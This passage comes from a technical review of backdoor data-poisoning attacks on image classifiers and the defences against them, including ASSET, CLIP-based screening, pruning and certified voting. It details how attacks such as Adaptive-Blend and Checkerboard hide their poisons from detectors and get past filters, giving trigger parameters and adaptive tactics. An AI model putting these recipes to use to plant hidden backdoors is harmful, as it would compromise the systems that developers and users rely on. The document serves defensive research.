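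When the network is trained from scratch, the method should do worse against attacks that put the trigger in the poisons. The network has learned to give those images the target label, so their neighbours are other poisons and clean images of the target class, all with the same label. An extractor trained on separate clean data might still reveal perturbed label-consistent poisons, if the perturbation also moves them towards another class in the extractor's feature space. It shouldn't reveal Narcissus poisons, because their trigger makes them resemble their own class even more.

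### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch: hiding mislabelled poisons

A poison doesn't need a correct label to blend in. Qi and colleagues used their two explanations of the separation to design mislabelled poisons that blend in. Their attacks add the trigger to images from all classes and randomly divide them into two groups. The payload images receive the target label and install the backdoor, while the regularisation images keep their correct labels.

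The regularisation images counteract both possible causes. If the trigger dominated, the network would misclassify these images. The network also can't rely on the trigger alone, because the same trigger appears with many labels. To fit all the training images, it has to combine the trigger with each image's content, which should bring the payload images closer to the clean ones.

Tang and colleagues' cover images have a similar purpose, but in their attack the source class determines which triggered images receive the target label. Qi and colleagues found that those poisons still separated clearly when the victim used ordinary data augmentation. The newer attacks choose at random which triggered images receive the target label, so the network has no such simple rule to learn.

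Regularisation images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker and more varied triggers in training than at test time:

- **Adaptive-Blend** overlays a faint picture on the image. The attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image at 15% opacity, then uses the whole picture at 20% opacity at test time. There are as many regularisation images as payload images.
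- **Adaptive-Patch** uses four small patches. Each training image gets one of them, partly transparent, and each test image gets two, fully opaque. There are twice as many regularisation images as payload images.

With 150 payload images in CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch. Their silhouette scores were 0.11 and 0.09, compared with at least 0.26 for the six older attacks in the study. Spectral signatures removed at most 13.3% of the payload images.

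Qi and colleagues then removed parts of Adaptive-Blend to find out which ones mattered:

| Version, with 150 payload images | ASR | Payload images removed by SPECTRE | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blended attack | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Varied, weaker triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularisation images only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

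The regularisation images did more than the varied triggers to hide the payload images, but they also lowered the attack success rate. The varied triggers recovered much of that loss. SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the payload images when the attacker used 50 regularisation images, and none when the attacker used 200. As the attacker added more, the attack success rate before filtering fell steadily, from 86.5% with 50 to 56.5% with 450.

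This is the most direct evidence about why poisons stand out, because the attacker changes what the network has to learn and the separation changes as predicted. It doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, since the regularisation images counteract both proposed causes. Poisons and clean images still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisons to draw the best linear boundary between the two groups.

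### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the dataset, so detecting backdoors "in a general sense" is impossible.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to classify them as cats. Yet cats in hats are plausible images with correct labels, so it isn't obvious that a filter should remove them. In the second, they changed nothing in the training data. Many ImageNet pictures of tennis balls also contain other things, so adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can act like a trigger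 and make an ordinary network classify that picture as a tennis ball.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption. Representation-based filters rely on poisoned and clean images being separable in the network's latent space, and Adaptive-Blend succeeds by violating this assumption. Other defences rely on the trigger being small, or on poisons not helping the network learn to classify clean images. The label-consistent attack can violate this last assumption because its poisons are still useful pictures of their class.

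Pan and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They cite a classic result in statistics, Le Cam's bound, by which the lowest possible error of a detector that has to tell two distributions apart is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image. They argue that poisons don't occur naturally, so TV is 1 and a perfect detector must exist.

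The two arguments are compatible. Le Cam's bound shows that a perfect detector exists for known distributions, but gives no way to find it without knowing them. Pan and colleagues' own method needs a set of clean images, which is the kind of outside information that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender must have. The assumption that poisons never occur naturally is reasonable when the trigger is a faint chessboard pattern over a whole photograph, but doubtful when it is an ordinary object such as a hat.

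The argument is strongest for correctly labelled poisons with natural objects as triggers. If a poison is mislabelled, a defender can check its label against what the picture shows, without relying on the rest of the dataset. Even when the labels are correct, planted triggers differ measurably from natural ones. The tennis ball works on a network trained on untouched data, whereas the Checkerboard trigger hardly works. But a defender can measure this difference only by training without the poisons, which requires already knowing which images they are.

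The argument also doesn't imply that correct labels defeat the filters, and in tests by Khaddaj and colleagues they didn't. After CIFAR-10 training data was filtered with spectral signatures, retrained networks classified at least 85.4% of triggered images correctly in both tests of the label-consistent attack with adversarial perturbations, about the same as for clean images. In three of four dirty-label tests, they classified 31% or fewer correctly. For the larger of the two label-consistent attacks, the figure was 85.6% with spectral signatures but only 51.2% with SPECTRE. SPECTRE was the better filter in Qi and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of the filters evidently depends on the set-up too.

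As an alternative to latent separability, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a network's average confidence in the given label, measured as a margin between scores, on images with a certain feature when the training data contains k other images with it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

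A working backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the network's response to the trigger rises from low to high as k increases. This doesn't prove that the backdoor is stronger than every natural feature, so Khaddaj and colleagues checked that assumption in eight settings, training 100,000 networks on random parts of the data in each. Using the true list of poisons, they scored how well the trigger's estimated strength on each image distinguished poisons from clean images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was at least 0.97 in seven settings, including all four with correctly labelled poisons.

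In the eighth attack, a dirty-label attack with many poisons, the result was 0.61. Half of the poisons were more than enough to install the backdoor, so adding another poison made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half raised the result to 0.99.

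## Which defences work when these filters fail?

No defence stopped every attack in the published tests. ASSET, a method that trains a network to separate poisons from clean images, has the best results on hidden-trigger poisons. It removed at least 92% of the poisons from the hidden-trigger attack, the label-consistent attack, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, but only 25% of the Checkerboard poisons. Other defences change the training procedure, repair the trained network or limit the influence of any one training image.

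### How ASSET separates poisons from clean images

A representation-based filter works only if the suspect network happens to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Pan and colleagues designed ASSET to create that separation. The developer trains an extra network, the detector, which requires a small set of trusted images. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled images.

Training alternates between two steps:

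1. Take a batch of trusted images and adjust the detector's weights to lower a loss on them.
2. Take a batch from the suspect training set and adjust the weights to raise a loss on it.

One step raises the loss on the suspect set, and the other lowers the loss on the trusted images. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects roughly cancel out for them. No trusted image contains the attacker's changes, so the second step does not offset the increase for the poisons. This applies whether or not the poisons have correct labels.

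On the trusted images, the detector minimises the variance of its scores for the k classes:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the score of class i and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average score. Lowering this loss makes the detector give every class the same score. On the suspect images, it raises the ordinary classification loss for the given label. With ten classes, equal scores give each class a probability of 0.1 and a classification loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Clean images should end up near this value and poisons above it.

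ASSET chooses a cut-off by setting aside the half of the suspect images with the highest loss and fitting a bell curve to the losses of the rest. It then removes every image whose loss lies far outside the curve. Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, ASSET doesn't require the developer to guess the number of poisons, but at least half of the training set must be clean.

### Why small numbers of poisons need a nested version

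The simple version fails when poisoned images are rare. With 25 poisoned images among 50,000 and a batch size of 128, only about one batch in 16 would contain one, so raising a batch's average loss would mostly raise the loss on clean images.

The detector also fails when the network learns the trigger slowly. It then needs long training, and a large network can memorise which images belong to the trusted set. Every suspect image ends up with a high loss, poisoned or not.

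Pan and colleagues solve both problems by first picking out the most suspicious images in each batch. They pass the suspect batch and a trusted batch through the network trained on the poisoned data, then use that network's outputs to train a very small network to label trusted images 0 and suspect ones 1. Clean images appear with both labels, so the small network gives them scores that aren't close to either, while poisons appear only with the label 1. The detector raises the loss only on the images that score closest to 1. Some of these images can be clean, as long as poisons are much more common among them than in the original batch.

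### Results in training from scratch and transfer learning

The table shows Pan and colleagues' results for ASSET on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy after filtering was at least as high as without a defence in all five cases.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | ASR without defence | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | All layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 0.75% | 100% | 1.2% |
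| Sleeper Agent | All layers, from scratch | 96.6% | 0.39% | 76.7% | 1.1% |
| Narcissus | All layers, from scratch | 92.0% | 0.34% | 99.7% | 9.7% |
| Hidden-trigger | Last layer | 95.6% | 0.34% | 56.4% | 3.4% |
| Sleeper Agent | All layers, pre-trained | 95.2% | 0.51% | 98.7% | 8.4% |

ASSET removed 23 of the 25 Narcissus poisons. In transfer learning, it removed an average of 97.2% of the poisons across four attacks on pre-trained networks, two of which used mislabelled poisons. SPECTRE, the best of the seven earlier methods, removed an average of 70.4%.

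A developer who trains a feature extractor on unlabelled images can use ASSET too. When 1% of the images contained a trigger called CTRL, ASSET removed 97.4% of the poisoned images, while Beatrix removed 73.4%.

ASSET's favourable results don't carry over to every new attack. In *Checkerboard*'s tests, ASSET found five of the 20 poisons in CIFAR-10 and flagged 38.5% of the clean images. Random flagging at that rate would have caught about eight poisons. On 100 ImageNet classes, ASSET found 11.2% of the 520 poisons and flagged 25.7% of the clean images. The losses of poisons and clean images overlapped heavily, even though ASSET had the usual 1,000 trusted images. These tests come from the paper that introduced the attack, just as the more favourable ones come from the paper that introduced ASSET.

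### When the attacker knows about ASSET

Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET against an attacker who has the training data, the trusted images and every detail of the method. The attacker trains a copy of the detector with weights $\theta_D$ and looks for a further change δ to each poison that lowers its loss:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L(x_{\text{poison}} + \delta, y, \theta_D)$$

The developer then trains a new detector on the altered data. Pan and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains the victim's network to have a high loss on the flagged images.

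| Attack, from scratch | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | ASR without defence | ASR after filtering | ASR after unlearning | Clean accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 41.4% | 37.3% | 95.6% | 20.3% | 0.5% | 71.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 85.4% | 0.14% | 34.2% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| Narcissus | 36.0% | 17.6% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The disguise worked best for the label-consistent attack. Unlearning still removed that backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 71.2% because the network also had to unlearn more than a third of the clean images.

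The disguise weakened the Narcissus and Sleeper Agent attacks. Without a defence, it reduced the ASR of Narcissus from 99.7% to 25.3%. An attacker who optimised the backdoor and the disguise together might avoid this loss, so the test is probably not the worst case.

ASSET removed at least 96% of the poisons from all three attacks when the attacker knew the method but used a different architecture from the developer's. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the detector's architecture secret. None of these tests covered the hidden-trigger attack or transfer learning.

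### Screening images with CLIP

A vision-language model such as CLIP can check whether an image matches its label without any training on the suspect data. This works well against mislabelled poisons, but a correctly labelled poison passes the check. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, therefore combine CLIP with a signal from the suspect network. Their method, CGD, computes the same loss for each image twice:

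$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad S_{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

CGD ranks the images by their loss under CLIP and by their loss under the suspect network after five passes through the data. It flags those with the highest loss under CLIP, which suggests a wrong label, and those with the lowest loss under the suspect network, which suggests a correctly labelled poison because the trigger makes the label easy to predict. It then fine-tunes the suspect network on the images that look clean, applies unlearning to the flagged ones and trains the network to match CLIP's predictions on them.

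CGD requires a public CLIP model but no trusted images, and it takes less than three minutes. Xu and colleagues compared it with other defences that don't need trusted images, after poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, which is half of the target class. Their comparison included the label-consistent attack and the faint-stripe attack of Barni and colleagues.

| Defence | Label-consistent: ASR | Clean accuracy | Stripes: ASR | Clean accuracy |
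|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 5.2% | 82.1% | 0.4% | 88.2% |
| DBD | 98.3% | 92.3% | 97.5% | 89.2% |
| ASD | 9.8% | 91.2% | 99.5% | 92.2% |
| Entropy pruning | 0.6% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 92.1% |
| CGD | 0.0% | 93.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% |

DBD first trains the feature extractor without labels, so that the network can't connect the trigger to a false label. This doesn't help when the label is true, and DBD barely weakened either backdoor. ASD also relies less on the suspect labels, starting with a weak clean network and gradually improving it. It stopped only one of the two attacks.

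CGD had the best results in the table, but it would probably have trouble finding Narcissus poisons. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, it detects correctly labelled poisons by their unusually low loss early in training. In *Checkerboard*, the losses of Narcissus poisons were similar to or higher than those of clean images. Anti-Backdoor Learning left Narcissus with an ASR of 97.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 91.4%. ESTI, a 2025 method that also separates images by their loss and needs 1% of the data to be trusted, left an ASR of 97.2%.

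CLIP itself may contain a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintentional backdoor in CC3M and in a popular public model trained on it. Xu and colleagues found that CGD still removed the victim model's backdoor when CLIP had one of its own, and that CLIP's backdoor did not spread to the victim model.

Developers who train CLIP themselves can filter out poisons before training. Huang and colleagues found that poisons have unusually few close neighbours in CLIP's feature space, so a standard outlier detector can find them by comparing how crowded the space is around each image with how crowded it is around that image's neighbours. The detector cleaned a dataset of about a million images in 15 minutes on four graphics cards, whereas existing methods for finding poisons failed.

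### Training that resists poisons

Another approach leaves the poisons in the data but makes them less effective. Borgnia and colleagues proposed CutMix, a strong form of data augmentation, as a defence. It pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas. The rectangle may cover a trigger in one corner, or carry the trigger onto an image with a different label.

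Augmentation can also help the attacker, as it did with Turner and colleagues' four-corner trigger. The networks in *Checkerboard* were trained with standard spatial augmentation, and the attack still had an ASR of 95.7%. A pattern that covers the whole image survives mirroring and small shifts. These results don't show that CutMix would fail, because it disrupts images much more than mirroring and small shifts do, but a developer shouldn't assume that every kind of augmentation is protective.

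Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training so that the developer makes poisons during training and teaches the network to classify correctly despite them. This should work best against attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and making fresh poisons throughout training takes extra computation. EPIC instead drops training images whose gradients are isolated from those of other images. It assumes that poisons have unusual gradients, which is risky for some attacks. PoisonSpot, which makes a related assumption, did worse than chance against Checkerboard.

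*HaS-Nets* uses trusted images throughout training rather than only at the end. In each round, it does the following:

1. Train the network on the currently selected suspect images.
2. Train it briefly on the trusted images, a step called healing.
3. Compare each suspect image's loss before and after healing to compute a trust index.
4. Use only the images with a high trust index in the next round.

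Healing should make an image easier to classify if training on it serves the same task as training on the trusted data. If the network relies on a trigger to classify a poison, healing should weaken that reliance and make the poison harder to classify. This could work for a label-consistent poison, even though its label is correct, because its perturbation makes the rest of the image hard to recognise. Why it would work for Narcissus is less clear, because its poisons have unaltered content and remain easy to classify without the trigger.

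The paper reports that the method reduced attack success rates from over 90% to less than 15% across its tests on images, text and sound. The method needs trusted data equal to 2% to 15% of the training set, or 1,000 to 7,500 images for CIFAR-10. The paper also introduces an attack that keeps poisons close to clean images in feature space by giving them uncertain labels, such as 40% target class and 20% each for three others, and tests the method against it. This attack requires control of the labels, so the test provides little evidence about a clean-label attacker who knows about the defence.

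### Repairing the finished network

A developer who has a suspect network can fine-tune it on trusted images or prune it by switching off the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Entropy pruning, which switches off neurons with an unusual distribution of activations, reduced the attack success rate of the label-consistent attack to 0.6% in Xu and colleagues' tests.

Three other repair methods barely affected the backdoor in *Checkerboard*. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network on a set of trusted images 5% the size of the training set and penalises neurons with large weights. ANP prunes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights. D3 pushes the weights away from their current values, on the assumption that the backdoor exists only in a narrow region around them.

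| Repair method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| FT-SAM | 94.5% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| ANP | 94.2% | 95.5% | 83.7% |
| D3 | 93.9% | 95.6% | 84.2% |

The paper suggests that the backdoor is spread across many features instead of concentrated in a few conspicuous neurons. This is plausible, but the tests measured only accuracy and attack success rate.

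Linear probing allows a simpler repair. The frozen feature extractor was not trained on the poisons, so the whole backdoor is in the last layer. A developer can remove every effect of the poisons by discarding that layer and training a new one on trusted images, but the difficulty is obtaining enough of them for every class.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Some methods search the trained network for a pattern that makes it output one class for almost any image. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such pattern for each class and flags the network if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. It was designed for small patches.

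This search is poorly suited to finding a faint pattern that covers the whole image. A 3-by-3-pixel patch can change the values in one colour channel by a total of at most 2,295 levels. Checkerboard changes each pixel by 10 levels, which adds up to about 10,240 over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. *Checkerboard* reports a Neural Cleanse anomaly index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on the ImageNet classes, both below the cut-off of 2. DeBackdoor is a 2025 method whose search includes invisible triggers. The best trigger it found for the true target class had a success rate of 7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet, below the 90% it needs to flag a network.

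Reconstruction can still work when the trigger is hidden from the training data, because the finished network still responds to the trigger. But the hidden-trigger attack usually works on images from only one source class, so a search for a pattern that works on images from every class could miss it. Searching each ordered pair of classes separately would address this, but 1,000 classes give 999,000 pairs.

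### Filtering images before classification

A developer can also try to remove the trigger from each image before the network classifies it. JPEG compression, like blurring, removes fine detail. On CIFAR-10, compression at quality 75 reduced Checkerboard's attack success rate to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points, to 91.5%.

An attacker who expects compression can adapt in the same way as for blurring, by using larger squares and more poisoned images. With these changes, the attack success rate at the same quality setting was 23.9%, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 94.6%.

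*Checkerboard* also tests a defender who knows the exact pattern. If Q is the checkerboard pattern, the defender estimates how much of it an image x contains and subtracts that amount:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot Q}{\|Q\|_2^2}\,Q$$

This left clean accuracy at 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and lowered the ASR to 50.0%, but the ASR rose to 89.2% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength. Both ASRs are surprisingly high, because in exact arithmetic the subtraction gives the same image whether or not the attacker added the trigger. A difference can remain only where pixel values hit the limits of black or white, and the paper doesn't show that this is enough to explain the attack's remaining success.

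### Partition and vote

Every defence described so far can fail against a new attack, but a certified defence guarantees that no attack using up to a certain number of poisoned training images can change a given prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a method by Levine and Feizi that achieves this guarantee by combining many networks.

In its basic form, the developer divides the training set into k separate groups, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. A poison belongs to only one group, so it can affect only one vote. (If altering an image could also move it to another group, it could affect two.) In the worst case, each poison switches one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by 2. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then m poisons can't change the result as long as

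$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

The guarantee covers every kind of poisoned image, including those with correct labels or hidden triggers. It applies to each test image separately because the gap between the classes varies by image.

The gap can't exceed k, so the developer needs more than 2m networks even if they all agree. The table applies this to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisons | Fewest networks | Training images per network |
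|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 20 | 41 | 1,220 |
| Narcissus | 25 | 51 | 980 |
| Label-consistent | 300 | 601 | 83 |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 1,001 | 50 |

These figures assume the best case. If the gap is only half of the votes, the developer needs about twice as many networks, each trained on half as many images. A network trained from scratch on 83 images, or about eight per class, would classify poorly, and the networks would often disagree. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that many features a network needs for good accuracy occur in only a few training images, so the method can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisons without losing much accuracy.

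Linear probing may suit this method better, because a last layer added to a good extractor needs fewer images and trains quickly. But a small dataset leaves fewer images for each group. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer test, which had 25 poisons among 2,500 images, the developer would need at least 51 last layers, each trained on about 49 images.

### What a team fine-tuning on collected images can do

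The most useful preparation is to collect trusted images from a source that an attacker could not have reached. About 1,000 unlabelled images are enough to run ASSET, which has the strongest published results against hidden-trigger poisons. In those tests, it removed less than 1% of the clean images. If the team has enough labelled trusted images, it can freeze a public feature extractor and train only the last layer on them, leaving the suspect images out of training.

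Limiting how many images of each class come from one source also helps, especially against the hidden-trigger attack, which needs poisoned images to make up a large share of the target class. Checking labels with CLIP takes little compute and catches mislabelled poisons, but passing this check doesn't show that a dataset is clean.

Hidden-trigger poisons rarely worked on a feature extractor the attacker hadn't prepared for, so a team gains some protection by not disclosing which one it uses. Fine-tuning all the layers helps against the original hidden-trigger attack but not reliably against later attacks. Checkerboard, for example, had attack success rates of 79% to 85% on three fully fine-tuned networks when 40% of the target class was poisoned.

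Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining several defences and testing them against attackers who know about them. Before relying on a filter, a team can do a small version of this by adding its own poisons to a copy of the dataset, running the filter, retraining the network and measuring the ASR that remains. The test should include a small number of poisons and a trigger that is stronger at test time than in training, since both have defeated filters that otherwise worked well.
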